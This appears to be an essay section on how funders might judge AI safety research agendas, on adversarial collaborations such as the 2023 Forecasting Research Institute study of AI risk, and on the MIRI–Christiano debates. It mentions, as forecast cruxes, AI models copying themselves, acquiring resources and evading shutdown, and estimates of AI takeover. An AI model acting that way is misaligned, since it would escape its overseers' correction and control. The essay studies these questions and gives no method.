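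Answering the second question requires people who understand why a result would be useful. They should look at a group's work over several years, because a dull paper may be a necessary step towards a better one. To keep these reviewers from being too lenient, the group could write down its aims in advance, and at least one critic could check whether it had met them. Before giving a verdict, the critic should describe the aims in words the group accepts. That test would have exposed the misunderstandings between Dewey and Soares much earlier.

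**For the third question, reviewers should give two numbers**: the probability they give the agenda's main premise, and the probability that the work succeeds if the premise is true. Suppose a supporter is 80% confident that developers will need a principled theory of how AI systems reason, and a critic is 10% confident. Both think that if developers need one, agent foundations has a 25% chance of supplying it in time. The supporter's overall estimate of success is 20% and the critic's is 2.5%. The average, about 11%, is neither reviewer's view and hides that they disagree only about the premise. A funder who saw all four numbers would know that another review of the mathematics couldn't resolve the disagreement.

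Reviewers shouldn't combine the three answers into a single score. A funder might reasonably support excellent work on an agenda that probably won't matter, especially if few others will pay for it, and reject careless work on one that probably will.

A full review on the scale of the 2016 one would be too expensive for most grants. But the third question concerns the whole agenda, so funders could share one set of answers and update it every year or two. Reviewers of individual papers and small grants could then spend their time on the first two questions.

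## Do structured disputes between camps settle anything?

Researchers who disagree about an agenda's main premise can try to design a test of it together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration. He proposed it because he was tired of the usual exchange in journals, where a critic attacks, the author replies and hardly anyone admits a mistake.

### How opponents work together

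An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by opponents who agree beforehand what each result would show. It has four steps:

1. The opponents write a statement of their dispute that both sides accept.
2. They design a study together and record their predictions before they see any data.
3. A neutral referee settles arguments about the design, and sometimes collects or analyses the data.
4. They publish the result together, whoever it favours, and set out in the same paper whatever they still disagree about.

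One of the clearest successes came before Kahneman named the method adversarial collaboration. Gary Latham had found that people worked as hard for goals assigned to them as for goals they had helped set, but Miriam Erez had found that assigned goals worked much worse. In 1988 they published joint experiments, with their colleague Edwin Locke as referee, and traced most of the difference between their results to the instructions. Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for the assigned goal, while Erez's had curtly told them what it was.

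Kahneman himself took part in another. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once income reached about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off at about $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth and keeps rising for the rest, so each side had been partly right.

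Structured disputes between camps rarely end in a clear resolution. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

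That could be because scientists defend their theories whatever happens, or because the results were mixed. A referee who had worked on several projects leaned towards the second explanation, saying both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. People who suspect their theory is wrong may also avoid taking part.

Most participants still thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey provides little evidence about collaborations that broke down.

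### The 2023 study of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, tried the method on AI in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events across many subjects. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested some of the worried participants.

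Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results of a structured dispute in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people left or a world economy below $1 trillion. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a private forum and met opponents in video calls. About 35 of the calls had a moderator.

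| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI outperforming people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
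| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate caused little of even this small shift. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

Both groups expected very capable AI and thought it could eventually do great harm, but they disagreed about how quickly. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

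Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the focus on extinction in a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. How the outcome is defined explains only part of the gap between the camps. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the camps' median answers were still 1% and 32%.

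### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. For each question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how a "yes" would change their estimate of the risk.

The best crux for bringing people together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

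| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk estimate before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, and a "no" would bring them closer. Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Using a compromise probability of about 22%, the gap between them should shrink on average by roughly one percentage point, or about 5% of its size.

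The expected agreement in this case comes from Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely the crux is. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap stays at 22.7 (0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2). If Blake's 15% is correct, it falls to 20.9. Someone whose beliefs are consistent can't expect new evidence to lower her estimate on average, or she would have lowered it already, so the figure doesn't measure stubbornness, though it is easy to misread that way.

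Sceptics who start with a very low estimate of the risk also can't consistently think they are likely to raise it by a large factor. A sceptic at 0.1%, for example, can give at most a 10% chance to later believing the risk is 1%. One question was therefore unlikely to close most of the gap, however reasonable the participants were.

Other questions were informative to only one group. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or an AI system caught seeking power. Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. This may be sensible deference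 to people who have seen new evidence, but a camp can also keep its view because its members are all waiting for each other to change their minds.

The study concerned the size of the danger, so it doesn't show which research agenda would reduce it. Its subtitle originally referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, but the subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), refers to its "limits".

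### How the cruxes stand in 2026

None of the cruxes had reached its deadline by October 2026. The one on explosive economic growth runs to 2070, and the rest run to 2030. A "yes" could come early, but a "no" on the METR question, which would do most to bring the groups together, can't come until the end of 2030.

Even a "yes" could lead to new disagreements about whether the criteria had been met and what the result meant. One reader asked whether a model that kept spare copies running would count as evading shutdown, or whether it would have to break into secured computing clusters. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous capabilities in time.

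In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. But this is weak evidence about the danger, since the median sceptic in the 2023 study would have raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems.

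### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have tried the method on a much larger scale. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find the right structure mainly at the back of the cortex.

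Supporters of both theories and researchers who favoured neither agreed on predictions together. The Cogitate Consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, implanted electrodes. It published the main results in *Nature* in 2025.

| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
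| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the brain represents what people see | Mainly the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex as well |
| When activity occurs | For as long as the picture is visible | In a burst when it appears and another when it disappears |
| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and visual areas, briefly |
| Main failed prediction | No lasting synchrony at the back | Almost no burst when the picture disappeared |

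Each theory also had some success. Activity in parts of the visual cortex lasted as long as the picture was shown, and the prefrontal cortex carried information about what kind of thing people saw. But it carried little about other details, such as which way a face was turned, and this was a second problem for workspace theory.

Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the results from the back of the cortex and suggested that the electrodes had been too sparse to pick up the missing synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory emphasised the prefrontal results and could point out that nobody in the experiment had needed to notice when a picture disappeared. In Lakatos's terms, both replies were repairs to the protective belt, but everyone could now see which predictions had needed repair.

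The worst hostility came from outside the collaboration. In September 2023, three months after the consortium first presented its findings, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated the theory as a leading one, and argued that the experiments hadn't tested its core claims. The philosopher David Chalmers, who thought the theory had many problems, compared the label to dropping a nuclear bomb on a regional dispute. Critics and supporters were still exchanging papers about the label in 2025.

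If two AI safety camps reached an agreement, a third would not have to accept it. For example, if oversight and interpretability researchers settled a dispute about detecting deception, someone in agent foundations could still reply that today's models were the wrong ones to test.

### MIRI's conversations with its critics

Many disputes in AI safety can't be settled by any experiment that both sides would accept, so people have tried talking instead. In late 2021 MIRI began publishing long conversations, mostly typed on a chat server, between Eliezer Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him. Those researchers included Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Paul Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy.

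Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI system able to do world-changing research would probably also pursue goals in a dangerously effective way. Ngo thought systems might become very useful before they became dangerous in this way. Much of their argument was about what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky relied on a general theory of rational agents, and Ngo wanted to know what the theory had correctly predicted in advance.

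Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano was about the speed of AI progress. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy over several years, with plenty of visible steps, while Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt jump. They had trouble finding anything to bet on because they made similar predictions for the next few years.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually disagreed about the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system would be capable of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Two companies' systems achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. Someone who had trusted both men's forecasts equally should now give Yudkowsky's about a 67% chance of being the better guide. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved it. One competition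 is still weak evidence about whether AI will transform the economy gradually or suddenly.

Christiano and MIRI's leaders had been arguing for years by then. Someone who knew the debate estimated in about 2019 that they had spent more than 25 hours, and possibly more than 100, discussing the merits of their agendas. In 2022 Christiano published a long list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, which is much easier to use than the conversations because readers can consider each claim separately. But the main disagreement remained. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, while Yudkowsky thought that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

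Some safety researchers doubted that MIRI's leaders should keep spending time on people they were unlikely to persuade. Others thought public arguments were valuable for newcomers, who haven't yet committed to an agenda and may judge more impartially. That seems plausible, but to know whether such a debate changes what new researchers work on, we would need to ask them before and after they read it. Organisations also keep some of their reasons confidential, so even a careful reader may not see the most important argument.

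### Passing as an opponent

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the **ideological Turing test** to check whether people understand their opponents. A believer in one view answers questions as an opponent would, and real believers in the opposing view try to spot the impostor. AI safety researchers often use a looser version, in which someone states an opponent's view in terms the opponent accepts.

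The person who estimated the hours thought that Christiano and MIRI's leaders could correctly state each other's positions on a fair number of questions, to a depth of one to three levels. Roughly, they could give the other side's argument and its answer to an objection, and sometimes its answer to the next objection.

The forecasting study used something similar. Participants had to summarise their opponents' views in the video calls, and at the end listed the other group's best arguments. The lists matched well, but the groups still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. This is fairly good evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. It isn't conclusive, because the organisers compared the lists themselves and never directly asked participants whether their opponents had understood them. Some participants complained that they had been misunderstood.

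Researchers can benefit from understanding a rival's agenda even if they don't agree with it. One researcher who had studied several agendas noticed that different camps sometimes work on the same problem under different names. In 2019 a widely read paper discussed "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that come to pursue goals of their own. Some of the remedies people proposed closely resembled earlier ones for what MIRI's circle had called "daemons". Researchers who knew both literatures could have saved themselves some work.

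### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

A funder can also offer prizes for arguments that change its views. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its probabilities for several claims about AI and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed those probabilities by stated amounts. FTX collapsed two months later, before the fund had awarded the main prizes.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller competition, the AI Worldviews Contest, on how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely a catastrophic loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Six essays won a total of $225,000. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI soon. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems' abilities to leap ahead of their alignment. The judges rewarded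 essays that had informed their thinking, but said they didn't endorse every conclusion.

All six winners argued in some way that AGI was further off or less dangerous than many safety researchers believed. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for paying for that criticism. But when it announced the winners, it didn't identify any grant that the essays had changed, and its spending on AI safety has since grown enormously. The essays may have influenced which grants it chose in ways that outsiders can't see, or other evidence may have outweighed them. The contest is good evidence that the funder was willing to hear criticism, but not that criticism affected its decisions.

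Critics can influence a funder's decisions more directly when the funder uses an explicit model. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had assumed that the economic benefits of treating children for intestinal worms didn't fade over time. After outside critics challenged this in 2022, GiveWell estimated that the correction would lower its estimate of the treatment's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, paid the critics $20,000 and said that an earlier correction would have changed some of its grants. If an AI safety funder published the probabilities behind a large grant, critics could correct them in the same way.

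### Disputes that a joint test could settle

Latham and Erez could settle most of their dispute because both accepted the same kind of experiment and could run it quickly. AI safety camps mostly disagree about systems that nobody has built, so for now their collaborations are more likely to clarify disputes than to end them.

The two interpretability camps have a better chance of settling their dispute, since they study the same kind of model. They could jointly test whether circuits found in OpenAI's specially built models help predict what ordinary models do. Evaluators from neither camp would choose the tasks and withhold the answers. Before starting, each camp would say how many correct predictions it expected, and how few would lead it to advise new researchers to work on something else.

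The camps might still interpret the result differently, as the consciousness researchers did. A funder could keep the dispute from continuing as before by announcing in advance how much money each result would move between the two approaches. The sum should be small the first time, in case the test is badly designed.
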